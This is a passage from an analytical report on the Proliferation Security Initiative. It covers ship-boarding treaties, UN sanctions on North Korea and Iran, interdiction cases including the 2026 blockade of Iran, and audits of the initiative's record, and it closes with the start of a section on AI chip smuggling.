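The protocol came into force on 28 July 2010, but governments were slow to join. *A Tentative Assessment* counted 33 parties in March 2013, with about 36% of the world's merchant tonnage. Just over twenty of them belonged to the PSI, which then had about a hundred members, so most of the countries that had pledged to strengthen international law against weapons trafficking had not joined the main treaty that did so. The US Senate approved the protocol in 2008, but the United States did not ratify it until 2015. Other countries have joined since 2013, but a flag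 state that has not joined still has no duty under the protocol to respond to boarding requests.

### The Beijing Convention

States did something similar for aircraft in the Beijing Convention of 2010, which came into force in July 2018. The convention mainly covers attacks on civil aviation, but it also makes it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by air, or to transport certain related materials knowing or intending that they will be used for such weapons.

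The convention has no counterpart to the boarding procedure, because nobody can board an airliner in flight. A country can still refuse a suspect flight or require it to land, and may now be able to charge someone with a crime once the aircraft is on the ground. If the flight stays over the high seas and in the airspace of friendly countries, the convention gives other governments no new way to stop it. The convention also does not cover military, customs or police aircraft, so it would not have affected Pakistan's C-130 flight to North Korea in 2002.

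### Has the law of the sea changed?

Some scholars think this activity could eventually create a customary right to board suspect ships without the flag state's consent, the outcome Bolton had favoured. Such a right would require both boardings and a general belief among states that the law allows them. According to *A Tentative Assessment*, Doolin (2006) and Garvey (2013) argued that the PSI might gradually produce a new exception to freedom of navigation. Byers, who had warned in 2003 about pre-emptive self-defence, suggested in 2007 that boarding treaties could themselves generate a customary rule if enough states signed them. Others have suggested that a state could already justify boarding a ship in a terrorism case as self-defence or as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's breach.

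Ahlström, by contrast, found that the promises in the Statement of Interdiction Principles about a member's own ships added nothing to existing law. He argued that any change should come through the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea itself, in a process open to more countries, and criticised the use of Security Council resolutions and the SUA amendments as "quick fixes" and "outflanking". But flag states had lost some of their exclusive control when governments acted against piracy and the slave trade, and he thought the same might one day happen with weapons trafficking.

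The evidence so far suggests that the agreements only set out how to obtain a flag state's consent. Each begins with a request to the flag state and preserves its right to refuse, which would be odd if the governments believed they could board without permission. The texts also provide that nothing in them prejudices either side's position on international law, so a flag state can sign without conceding a wider right to board. Byers's argument would be stronger if the agreements had kept spreading, but the United States signed its last two in 2010 and large registries have not joined. Croatia, one of the eleven partners, would not accept silence as permission.

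## North Korean and Iranian cargoes under UN sanctions

A boarding agreement can get a navy onto a suspect ship, but the navy can keep the cargo only if some law forbids the shipment. The UN Security Council can create such a law through a binding decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council's Resolution 1718 banned trade with the country in missiles, other major weapons and goods for its weapons programmes. If the So San had sailed after that, Yemen could not lawfully have bought the missiles it carried.

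### What the inspection clauses require

The detailed rules on inspecting ships came in *Resolution 1874*, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 12 June 2009 after a second North Korean test.

The Council "calls upon" states to inspect cargo in their ports that is going to or from North Korea if they have reasonable grounds to believe it contains banned goods. As in Resolution 1540, the phrase is closer to an appeal than an order, so a state that never opens a container does not disobey an order. If an inspection does find banned goods, the resolution both authorises and obliges all states to seize and dispose of them.

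On the high seas, the Council again calls on states to inspect suspect ships, but only "with the consent of the flag State". A flag state that refuses must send the ship to "an appropriate and convenient port" for local officers to inspect. The text doesn't specify who chooses the port, so North Korea could try to name one of its own. If the flag state neither consents nor sends the ship to port, the state that wanted the inspection must report this to the Council's sanctions committee, and the resolution provides no other remedy.

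The resolution does not allow a navy to board a ship by force. The Council acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force. The resolution does forbid states to provide fuel or supplies to North Korean ships that they have reasonable grounds to believe are carrying banned goods, except for humanitarian reasons or after an inspection. This adds some practical pressure, since a small freighter may need to refuel on a long voyage.

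The resolution also made dual-use goods easier to interdict, because it extended the ban on North Korea to everything on two of the supplier groups' lists of nuclear goods, including one of dual-use equipment. If the container of precision-machined parts from the earlier examples is on a Marshall Islands freighter bound for North Korea, and the parts are on one of these lists, officers can use the boarding agreement to seek consent to a search and seize the parts under the resolution. They no longer have to prove what the buyer intends to do with the parts. When the Council adopted the resolution, the Arms Control Association noted that it gave states legal authority to seize what they found.

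A year later the Council wrote similar clauses into Resolution 1929 on Iran, but made them weaker at sea.

| | Resolution 1874 (North Korea) | Resolution 1929 (Iran) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect cargo in port | The Council calls on states to inspect it | The same |
| Suspect ship on the high seas | The Council calls on states to inspect it with the flag state's consent | The Council notes that states may ask for the flag state's consent, and calls on states to cooperate |
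| If the flag state refuses | It must send the ship to a port for inspection | No such duty |
| If inspectors find banned goods | States may seize them, and must | The same |
| Fuel and supplies | Banned for North Korean ships reasonably suspected of carrying banned goods | Banned for Iranian-owned or Iranian-contracted ships on the same condition |

Resolution 1929 was also more divisive. Brazil and Turkey voted against it and Lebanon abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010). The other twelve members, including Russia and China, voted for it.

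The Council tightened the North Korean rules in 2017. An early American draft of Resolution 2375 would have let navies use force to inspect certain ships, but the final text kept the flag state's right to refuse. But if a flag state neither consents to inspection nor sends the ship to port, the sanctions committee must consider blacklisting the ship. If the committee blacklists it, the flag state must remove it from its register. Resolution 2397, adopted that December, required states to impound any ship in their ports that they reasonably believed had carried banned goods. The following May, the Proliferation Security Initiative's partners (2018) issued a joint statement supporting enforcement of both resolutions.

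### Two ships that turned back

The Kang Nam 1, a small North Korean freighter, was the first ship to test Resolution 1874. It left the port of Nampo on 17 June 2009, five days after the vote. American officials suspected that it was taking weapons to Myanmar, and the US destroyer John S. McCain followed it south.

The ship flew North Korea's flag, so there was no realistic prospect of consent to board it. North Korea had a duty to send the ship to a port for inspection, but it had said it would treat an interception as an act of war. The Americans could follow the ship and ask countries on the route to refuse it fuel, or to search it if it entered their ports. Singapore, where it might have refuelled, said it would act appropriately if the ship arrived with banned cargo. The Kang Nam 1 turned round at the end of June and arrived back in North Korea on 6 July. Nobody had boarded it, and what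 it was carrying has never become public.

The M/V Light was legally an easier case because it was registered in Belize, which had a boarding agreement with the United States and gave permission to board. It too was sailing from North Korea to Myanmar, in May 2011, and American officials suspected that it was carrying missile technology.

That June, The New York Times reported that the US destroyer McCampbell had caught up with the ship south of Shanghai and asked four times to board. The North Korean master refused each time. His refusal had no legal force because the flag state had already consented. The boarding agreement also allowed reasonable force against anyone who obstructed a search. If the boarding party had found missile parts, Resolution 1874 would have obliged the United States to seize them. The Americans did not board, although they had the authority that Spain and the United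 States had lacked over the So San's cargo.

Belcher writes only that the United States held back "for political reasons". The most likely reason is fear that the crew would fight or that North Korea would retaliate. The Nautilus Institute's *UNSC Anti-North Korea Resolution a Recipe for Conflict?* had warned in 2009 that inspecting North Korean ships could start a conflict. The two voyages suggest that American officials also took this danger seriously. They were free to hold back because the resolution asks states to inspect ships at sea but does not require them to.

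Instead, the Americans kept the M/V Light under surveillance and urged Southeast Asian governments, including Myanmar's, to inspect the ship if it came into port. A few days after the encounter, the ship stopped and returned to North Korea.

Belcher cites the voyage as evidence that the PSI has been a success, and there is a good argument for this. Myanmar did not receive the cargo, at least on that ship, and nobody was hurt. North Korea paid for a wasted voyage and learned that a foreign flag would not protect its cargo. Other customers may have concluded that North Korea could not guarantee delivery.

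But North Korea kept the M/V Light's cargo and could send it again by another ship or by air. Intelligence agencies also learned much less than they would have from a seizure. The centrifuge parts from the BBC China let the American and British governments show others what Khan was selling, and they got nothing comparable from the M/V Light.

When a ship turns back, it also becomes impossible to check whether the suspicion was right. In 1993 the United States was convinced that the Yinhe, a Chinese ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none. If the Yinhe had turned back instead, American officials might have counted it as a shipment stopped. The same mistake is possible with the Kang Nam 1, whose cargo some observers at the time suspected was harmless.

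A ship that turns back is therefore most fairly counted as a delayed delivery, though we don't know how long the delay lasts or, sometimes, whether the cargo existed. A delay matters more if the buyer needs the goods soon or the seller has few other routes, and matters little if a cargo aircraft can make the same trip a month later.

The PSI could do nothing about the Kang Nam 1's flag, although its members could help by watching their ports. Belize, which consented to a boarding of the M/V Light, had made both the PSI's general pledge and a specific agreement to handle such requests. Its consent is probably the clearest public example of a boarding agreement working as its drafters intended, even though no boarding followed.

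### The Wise Honest

A state can avoid having to force a boarding by waiting for the ship to enter a port and then going to court. In March 2018 the Wise Honest, one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers, loaded coal at Nampo, although the Security Council had banned North Korean coal exports in August 2017. Indonesia detained the ship in early April, in waters where its officers had jurisdiction.

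U.S. federal prosecutors in New York then obtained a warrant in July 2018 to seize the ship itself. They made the case public in May 2019, when they asked a court for civil forfeiture of the ship. In this type of lawsuit, the government claims property involved in a violation of the law, without having to convict the owner of a crime. Indonesia handed the ship over, and it arrived in American Samoa that month. In October the court ruled for the government, which then sold the ship.

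The ship's connection to the United States was mostly financial. Prosecutors said that its operators had paid for equipment, repairs and other services in dollars, and that more than $750,000 had passed through American banks that did not know whom they were serving. These payments breached American sanctions law. Without them, a court in New York would have had difficulty claiming authority over a North Korean ship carrying North Korean coal through Indonesian waters.

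The UN ban on coal gave Indonesia a reason to detain the ship, and the American lawsuit made its loss permanent. North Korea lost a large ship that could have made many more voyages. It called the seizure robbery and demanded the ship back, but the ship's owner did not defend the case in court. The other claims to the ship came from American families who had won judgments against North Korea over the deaths of relatives.

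Indonesia had never joined the PSI and had been one of its early critics, yet it took the step on which the rest of the case depended. This suggests that a country can help with an interdiction without joining the coalition. A binding UN decision, a ship within reach of local officers and an American request were enough.

The method is slow, however. Eighteen months passed between the detention and the court's ruling. It also depends on a government willing to detain the ship and then give it up. If a smuggler pays in another currency, American prosecutors may have no case.

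### Iran's sanctions lapse and return

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, replaced Resolution 1929 and the earlier Iran resolutions with restrictions that would expire in stages. The restrictions on missiles ended on 18 October 2023.

On that day 47 members of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) issued the *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023). They promised to interdict missile-related goods, including drone parts, going to or from Iran, to exchange information quickly, to strengthen their laws and to support interdictions. These promises closely follow the four paragraphs of the PSI's founding Statement, but they name a target, which the founders had avoided doing.

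The 2023 statement could not replace the restrictions that had just expired because, like the founding Statement, it added no legal authority. An officer who found missile parts bound for Iran still needed a national law or some other sanction to justify keeping them.

Several of the countries best placed to help did not sign. Among the countries with boarding agreements, Panama, Belize, Cyprus, Croatia and Antigua and Barbuda signed, but six others did not, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have large ship registries. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose ports handle a great deal of transshipped cargo, did not sign either. All eleven founders signed. Of the twenty countries in the Operational Experts Group in 2009, only Russia, Singapore and Turkey did not.

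The UN ban came back two years later. Resolution 2231 had a "snapback" procedure that let a party to the 2015 deal complain that Iran was not keeping its side. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto, which normally blocks sanctions, to restore them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for continued relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The G7's foreign ministers said the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September.

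Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026) reproduces a State Department announcement that lists six resolutions as back in force and says they authorise the seizure of banned cargo. In January 2026 the United States met 40 other countries in Prague to discuss enforcement, and several were to receive American technical help.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the old resolutions took effect again. At a UN Security Council meeting on the Iran sanctions committee, Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had ended them in 2015 and had itself expired on 18 October 2025. China gave the same expiry date at a later meeting, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*. The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* rejects the European complaint as flawed and denies that it could create obligations for anyone.

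The text of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, since it made the old sanctions return automatically unless the Council voted otherwise. The objectors' best argument is that the complaint was invalid, for example because the Europeans had not kept their side of the deal. Whoever is right, if China does not recognise the ban, its customs officers will not inspect cargo under it, and China is unlikely to let a foreign navy search a Chinese ship to enforce it.

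The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) cites European intelligence sources who named four ships that carried 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate from China to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas that autumn. One arrived two days after UN sanctions returned and the other three in mid-October. Iran can turn the chemical into ammonium perchlorate, which makes up about 70% of the fuel in most of its solid-fuelled missiles. There is no public sign that anyone tried to stop these ships. The main international list of missile goods names ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate, so even a willing port state would have had to show what Iran wanted the sodium perchlorate for.

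### The boarding off Sri Lanka

The United States apparently did stop another cargo from China. In November 2025, an American special operations team boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, seized part of its cargo and let the ship continue, according to *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report of 12 December. The American forces later destroyed the goods.

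The operation probably happened, but the public evidence comes from a single newspaper report. Faucon and Seligman relied on unnamed American officials and another person familiar with the operation. The military command that carried it out declined to comment, and the Iranian and Chinese governments did not reply. TRT World's *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China* (2025) and reports from many other outlets summarised the Journal's story without confirming it. No government has published the ship's name, its flag or the legal ground for boarding it.

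The most important missing detail is the ship's flag, because Resolution 1929 did not allow the United States to board without the flag state's consent. The Maritime Executive called the operation consistent with the resolution, but its summary of the rules leaves out this condition. The magazine also suggested that the ship was the Honestar, a bulk carrier registered in Panama. The US Treasury had sanctioned that ship on 12 November for carrying a machine tool used in making gyroscopes for missiles.

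If the guess is right, the Americans could have obtained consent easily, because Panama's boarding agreement treats a failure to reply as permission. But the guess rests on little more than the timing and the type of goods. The Treasury's notice concerned an earlier delivery, and it would be odd for the government to publicise a ship that its own forces were about to intercept or had just secretly intercepted. The ship could also have been stateless, or its owner or master might have agreed to the search.

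The legal basis for the seizure is slightly clearer. One official described the goods as dual-use components that could be useful for Iran's conventional weapons. Another source said they were going to companies that buy parts for Iran's missile programme. The reinstated resolutions ban listed missile technology, as well as major conventional weapons and their parts, so the goods could well have been illegal under either description. Before 27 September, the United States would have found it harder to identify an international ban that applied.

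Destroying the seized goods would also have been permitted, since Resolution 1929 mentions destruction as a way to dispose of them. But a state that seizes cargo under the resolution must report it to the Iran sanctions committee within five working days, and Russia denies that this committee still exists. China and Russia could therefore regard the operation as an unlawful boarding followed by the destruction of lawful goods.

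American forces have also seized weapons on their way from Iran. Faucon and Seligman note that in January 2024 American forces confiscated missile parts near Somalia that were bound for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. American prosecutors described the boat as unflagged, which would mean there was no flag state to ask for consent.

### The blockade of 2026

During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US Navy stopped ships without seeking any of these permissions. It began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, according to MarineLink's *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action* (2026). The United States lifted the blockade in June after the two sides reached a draft understanding, and reimposed it on 14 July when the understanding collapsed. Pavithran's *Iran blockade* reported later that month that American forces had boarded a tanker in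 the Arabian Sea and redirected 12 ships.

By 5 October, US forces enforcing the blockade of Iran had redirected 130 ships and disabled three that refused to comply. They had also destroyed 13 commercial vessels, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026), a reprinted release from US Central Command. The command said those vessels had been violating the blockade or belonged to a smuggling network run by Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In November it extended the policy to ships that had never been near Iran but had taken on Iranian cargo from another ship at sea. It said these ships might be "stopped, boarded, diverted, captured", or sent to the Iranian port where the cargo came from.

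These are the rights of a state at war. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, such a state may declare a blockade of the enemy's coast. It must announce the blockade, keep enough force in place to make it effective, and apply it to ships of every nationality. Its warships may then capture any merchant ship that tries to get through, and may attack one that clearly resists after a warning. They may also stop neutral ships elsewhere on the high seas and search them for contraband.

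Unlike a blockading navy, a peacetime navy has to ask the flag state for permission and needs a law against the cargo. A blockade covers ordinary trade in both directions, so American forces could turn back a tanker carrying oil out of the enemy's ports, even though that oil is not contraband.

The Pacific Archer case shows how little the flag state matters in a blockade. On 26 November, American aircraft fired at the stern of the bulk carrier in the Gulf of Oman and disabled its propulsion, according to a military statement relayed by Semblen's *US naval blockade of Iran, Iranian response*. ABC 10 News San Diego's *US military disables merchant ship trying to run blockade of Iranian ports* (2026) also reported the attack. The ship was registered in Palau, which had signed the PSI's statement on Iran in 2023. In peacetime, the Americans would have needed Palau's permission even to inspect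 the cargo.

Neither the PSI nor the reinstated UN sanctions provided this authority. PSI members promised to act within the ordinary law of the sea and offered each other only consent and cooperation. The Council imposed the sanctions under Article 41, as it did with those on North Korea. A state must be in an armed conflict before it can use belligerent rights, and whether it may lawfully start one is a separate question. Governments that think the United States had no right to attack Iran may also reject the blockade, even if they accept all the UN sanctions.

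The blockade stopped far more trade than any known interdiction by consent. MarineLink reported that Iran's crude oil exports had been near a standstill for months, although some liquefied gas and jet fuel got out. Most of the ships the navy dealt with turned back, as the Kang Nam 1 had. Turning ships back was a better measure of success in the blockade because the aim was to keep Iran from trading, and tankers that went home had not sold their oil. The blockade was possible only because the United States was willing to shoot at ships that kept going, a risk it had not been prepared to take with the M/V Light.

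### The PSI's statement of October 2026

On 2 October 2026, while the blockade was under way, 56 PSI members renewed their peacetime promises in a joint statement marking a year since the UN sanctions returned. They included Lithuania (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania joins statement backing UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026), as well as Greece and Cyprus (Γαραντζιώτη, *Κύπρος και Ελλάδα συμμετέχουν σε κοινή δήλωση 56 χωρών για επαναφορά περιορισμών*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). Greek companies own one of the world's largest merchant fleets.

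The most detailed account is *56 دولة تتعهد بحرمان إيران من امتلاك مواد لبرنامجيها النووي والصاروخي* (2026), from the Egyptian news site Vetogate. The 56 signatories promised to prevent direct and indirect transfers to or from Iran of goods that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, including drones. The promise covers goods that leave or cross the signatories' territory. They also agreed to observe the restored limits on arms, share information quickly, review their national laws where necessary and take steps to support interdictions.

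Much of this repeats the 2023 statement, but the legal position had changed. In 2023 the signatories promised to keep acting after a UN restriction had expired. In 2026 they promised to carry out UN sanctions that they considered binding, including the duty to seize banned goods found in an inspection. The 2026 statement also added nuclear goods and conventional arms to the missiles and drones covered in 2023. The promise about indirect transfers is aimed at routes like the one through Dubai that supplied Libya.

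The signatories also backed Operation Economic Outcast, an American sanctions campaign against Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*. This goes further than carrying out the Council's decisions, because American sanctions do not bind other countries. Critics argued in 2003 that the PSI served American policy while claiming to be a common cause, and a joint endorsement of one member's own sanctions supports that criticism better than the founding Statement did. But each country chose whether to sign, and the reported pledges do not include helping with the blockade.

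The number of signatories had grown from 47 to 56 in three years, still less than half of the coalition. The *APER Joint Statement*, from a Proliferation Security Initiative exercise in Tokyo in December 2025, put the initiative's membership at 116 states. Russia, a member since 2004, does not accept that the sanctions in the new statement exist. China, where the cargo seized off Sri Lanka began its journey, has never joined.

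## The PSI's overall record

PSI members keep most of their interdictions secret, so the public case that the coalition works rests largely on totals that officials gave without naming the ships. The Congressional Research Service found three such totals, all from the Bush administration.

### The official counts

| Date | Official | Period | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2005 | Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state | The previous nine months | The PSI was responsible for 11 interdictions |
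| 23 June 2006 | Robert Joseph, under secretary of state | April 2005 to April 2006 | Partners had worked together "on roughly two dozen separate occasions" to stop transfers to weapons and missile programmes |
| 18 July 2006 | Joseph | Not specified | The PSI had "played a key role in helping to interdict more than 30 shipments" |

Joseph added that PSI cooperation had stopped exports to Iran's missile programme and an export of equipment related to heavy water, which some reactors use and can help a country make plutonium for weapons. The third total may contain nothing new, since the first two add up to about 35 and the periods they cover overlap by roughly two months.

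Later figures are hard to find. Joseph, Koch and colleagues mention that John Rood, the acting under secretary, gave reporters another summary in May 2008, but do not give a figure from it. In 2011 Belcher credited the PSI with "more than two dozen" interdictions, fewer than Joseph had claimed five years earlier, so she was probably using an older count. There seems to be no official total since then.

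Outsiders can't check these claims because the officials did not identify the cargoes. Governments were already cooperating on interdictions before 2003, so some of the shipments would probably have been stopped anyway. The claims also differ in strength, since being "responsible for" an interdiction is more than playing a key role in helping with one. An "occasion" might be a refused export licence rather than a ship turned back.

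If the first two totals are accurate, interdictions rose from about 1.2 a month to two. The Congressional Research Service points out that a rise could come from more smuggling or better intelligence. Suppose smugglers send 40 shipments one year and governments stop 10, then smugglers send 100 the next year and governments stop 20. Interdictions would double, but the number of shipments getting through would rise from 30 to 80. Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many shipments there are, so nobody can calculate the share that governments stop.

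American officials later stopped counting PSI interdictions. State and Defense Department officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they could not credit successful interdictions to PSI activities. According to GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012), they said that the PSI builds countries' capacity to interdict, but that "actual interdictions are not performed as part of PSI". By that definition the total is zero, though Rice's 11 interdictions may still have happened. Officials can credit the PSI with everything its members do together or with nothing, and at different times they did both with the BBC China seizure.

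### What the auditors found

GAO first audited the PSI in September 2006. That report is classified, but GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) summarises it. The auditors found that American agencies lacked the policies and procedures to plan and manage their PSI work, and had no indicators to measure its results. They recommended that the State and Defense Departments fix these gaps. They also recommended a strategy for recurring problems after interdictions that the United States could not solve alone, such as who should compensate the owner of a seized cargo. The agencies rejected the recommendations, and their reasons are also classified.

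Congress sided with GAO in an August 2007 law, in which it called on the president to issue a directive strengthening the PSI, required reports on the initiative's activities and budget, and told GAO to keep reviewing it. For the 2008 audit, GAO examined agency documents and interviewed officials from the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security Departments and staff at five military commands.

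GAO found no directive and no budget report, and the one report that had arrived was five months late. The administration argued that an eight-page directive from 2002 already covered interdiction. GAO replied that this directive predated the PSI and did not address its meetings, exercises or outreach. The Defense Department had made the most progress, with written guidance and $800,000 a year for PSI activities. Among the law-enforcement agencies, only Customs and Border Protection had written guidance. No agency had a way to measure results.

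GAO also found that the United States was working mainly with the 19 other countries in the Operational Experts Group. More than 70 other PSI members were not invited to the group's meetings. When the FBI held a workshop in 2006 on recognising weapons-related goods, it invited only those 19 countries.

This time GAO recommended that the law-enforcement agencies adopt policies and indicators, and that the Defense and State Departments work more with members outside the leading group. The agencies agreed and adopted joint guidance in 2010 and 2011. In September 2010, eight of the 17 delegations at an Australian exercise and planning meeting came from outside the leading group. GAO closed both recommendations as implemented.

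But the agencies still could not measure results when GAO reviewed the PSI again in 2012. The State Department had set a target of 100 member states for 2009, missed it, and set no membership target for the next two years. It rejected GAO's advice to develop a framework for measuring results, arguing that the PSI must not "grade" its members. Congress ended the annual reports in 2015. That year, according to GAO, the State Department still maintained that the PSI did not lend itself to quantifiable measures of success.

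The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI* described the 2008 findings as apparent evidence of a dispute between the agencies and Congress over how to run the initiative. This is fair, because GAO was auditing American management and did not investigate whether particular shipments got through. A badly documented programme can still stop ships, but the audits weaken the official claims of success because the agencies making those claims had no systematic way to check them.

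### What exercises can show

Belcher bases her case for the PSI less on the counts than on the habits it has created. She argues that exercises let officials build relationships and find where their procedures are incompatible, and that the exercises have given members contact points and shared practices that the founding Statement lacked. Officials also told her that relationships formed through the PSI had helped diplomats negotiate the Beijing Convention on weapons transport by air.

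There is some evidence for this. In 2011 the Colombian police asked the FBI for PSI-related training. The FBI could not afford to provide it, but used its PSI contacts to put the Colombians in touch with Spanish police, who had already scheduled a suitable course for Latin American countries. Exercises can also lead to enforcement. *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, records that ships on a 2013 exercise off West Africa stopped a vessel suspected of breaking Gambian fishing law. The contacts and boarding skills were evidently real, although neither example involved a weapons shipment.

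But the benefits were unevenly spread. Members held 36 exercises between September 2003 and September 2008, but countries outside the leading group hosted or co-hosted only six. The exercises were also slow to cover what happens after a ship reaches port. American officials told GAO that the first live exercise mostly about law enforcement took place in New Zealand in September 2008, almost five years after Italian and American officials unloaded the BBC China. Military exercises were poorly suited to practising this work because some countries' constitutions or politics keep soldiers out of police operations.

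Exercises are also meant to attract new members, but attendance is a poor guide to who will join. India and Malaysia both observed a Japanese exercise in October 2007. Malaysia joined more than six years later, and India was still not a member in 2018. South Korea joined on 26 May 2009, the day after North Korea's second nuclear test, even though North Korea had warned that it would treat South Korea's joining as an act of war. American officials told GAO that South Korea had joined because of its participation in PSI activities, but the test is a likelier explanation for the timing.

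GAO suggested a better measure, which was to track workshop attendees and see whether their countries later changed their laws. The agencies had not done this systematically by 2012. Still, the PSI would not have to stop many shipments to be worth the money, since the Defense Department reported spending only about $519,000 on it in one year, excluding salaries and ship fuel.

### Who joined and who stayed out

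The PSI grew fastest at the beginning, but early figures sometimes mix members with supporters. *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters?* (Persbo and Davis, 2004) counted 16 participants in May 2004 and about 60 states that had indicated support. Joseph, Koch and colleagues count more than 60 endorsements by March 2004. The later, looser definition of membership requires only that a state endorse the Statement. By that definition, the PSI had 93 members in 2008 and 98 in 2010. Malaysia became the 103rd in April 2014. Five African states joined at or around a meeting in Marrakesh in early 2024, and Madagascar became the 112th member that March. There were 116 members by the Tokyo exercise of December 2025.

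Libya and Yemen, the buyers in the BBC China and So San cases, are both members. The countries that the PSI's supporters most wanted as members have mostly not joined. In 2009 Joseph, Koch and colleagues named eight such countries: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Only Malaysia had joined by March 2024. One of the other seven could be among the four states that joined after that, but such a large country would probably have attracted attention by joining.

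The gaps in the PSI's membership matter most when a ship needs to stop. Suppose a freighter is carrying missile parts from Nampo in North Korea to Bandar Abbas in Iran. It sails down the Chinese coast, through the South China Sea and the Strait of Malacca, and then past India and Pakistan. It passes several PSI members on the way, including South Korea, Vietnam, Singapore, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Oman, but they can do little unless it calls at one of their ports. If it needs fuel, it can stop in China, Indonesia, India or Pakistan, none of which has promised to search it. Malaysia's decision to join removed one set of ports on the Strait of Malacca, but the freighter can still use Indonesia's ports on the other side.

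A cargo going on to the Mediterranean would usually pass through the Suez Canal, which Egypt controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that the canal is so tightly regulated that officials may be able to delay a ship and find a reason to board it. The BBC China went through without being stopped. Most other countries on the cargo's route have since joined the PSI, including Malaysia, where the parts were made, and the United Arab Emirates, where they were moved to another ship. Pakistan and South Africa, where Khan's network also had people or factories, had still not joined in 2018.

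Non-members sometimes help anyway, as Indonesia did with the Wise Honest. But they have not promised their help in advance, so other governments have to persuade them while the ship is moving.

In March 2006 Indonesia refused a direct request from Rice to join the PSI, saying that it contravenes the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Three months later its defence minister said the government was considering partial participation, case by case. This suggests that Indonesia objected more to making a general promise than to stopping particular cargoes. Its legal argument has some basis, since Ahlström had a similar doubt about the promise to stop ships in territorial waters.

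Besides its early worries about legality and a blockade of North Korea, China raised concerns about sovereignty. In the negotiations over Resolution 1540, it objected to the word "interdict" and, according to Belcher, insisted that the resolution not mention the PSI. It accepted a call for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" instead. China could therefore accept a duty to work with other governments against smugglers, but not wording that might encourage them to stop ships. It also stayed away from the 2007 exercise in Japan, reportedly to avoid antagonising North Korea.

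### The problem of measuring deterrence

Supporters argue that interdictions are the wrong measure of the PSI's success because it was meant to deter smugglers. Belcher writes that the aim was to make interdictions unnecessary. But an absence of interdictions could mean that the PSI had deterred all smuggling, that smugglers had learned to avoid every patrol, or that members had stopped looking.

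Joseph, Koch and colleagues believe the PSI has deterred smugglers "in specific cases and even in general", but they admit this is hard to prove. They report that other smugglers changed their methods to avoid interdiction, sometimes after a pause. A smuggler who abandons a route and finds another six months later looks deterred at first, and the PSI's members may never see the new route.

Persbo and Davis proposed a more useful test when the PSI was a year old. They asked whether it was reducing the flow of weapons materials to the countries seeking them and raising the political and economic costs of trafficking. Even when no ship is stopped, a smuggler might pay more for transport, split an order into smaller consignments, or lose a supplier who decides the risk is too high. Intelligence agencies may have evidence of this, but little of it is public. The M/V Light's wasted voyage is one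 of the few known examples, though the pressure on the seller in that case included an American destroyer.

### Iran and North Korea

The programmes of North Korea and Iran, the PSI's main targets, are the hardest test of its record. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between October 2006 and September 2017, all after the PSI began, and launched a long-range Taepo-Dong II missile in April 2009. Iran put a satellite into orbit in February 2009, and by 2015 its nuclear programme was advanced enough for it to trade limits on the programme for sanctions relief. Interdiction also did not prevent Syria, another country that worried the PSI's founders, from building what was probably a reactor for making plutonium. Israel stopped that project by bombing the site.

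For a sceptic, North Korea's nuclear tests are stronger evidence against the PSI than anything in the audits. North Korea had already carried out two tests when Belcher called the PSI a success in 2011, and it carried out four more afterwards. If success means keeping nuclear weapons from the countries that most worried its founders, the PSI failed with North Korea.

But this is a harsh standard for a coalition that can only act on goods in transit. North Korea's programme was well advanced by 2003, and Pakistan had reportedly already supplied it with centrifuge designs and machinery. Interdiction cannot take back a design, and it matters less once a country can make the parts itself. North Korea also shares a land border with China, so some of its imports can arrive without passing a PSI member. The tests therefore don't rule out that interdictions slowed its programme or made it more expensive.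 Joseph's claim about the heavy-water equipment, if accurate, would be an example of such a delay in Iran. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time either country lost.

Libya was a much easier target because it was buying its whole plant from abroad and could not replace a lost shipment from its own factories. The PSI's methods should work best against a buyer like that, even though the coalition itself probably made little difference to the BBC China seizure. The methods are much weaker against a country that already has the knowledge, some domestic production and a neighbour that will not search its cargo.

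## How AI chips reach buyers barred from having them

China's AI industry, like Libya's centrifuge programme, has relied heavily on equipment from abroad. Of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most of the chips in reported smuggling cases come from the American company Nvidia.

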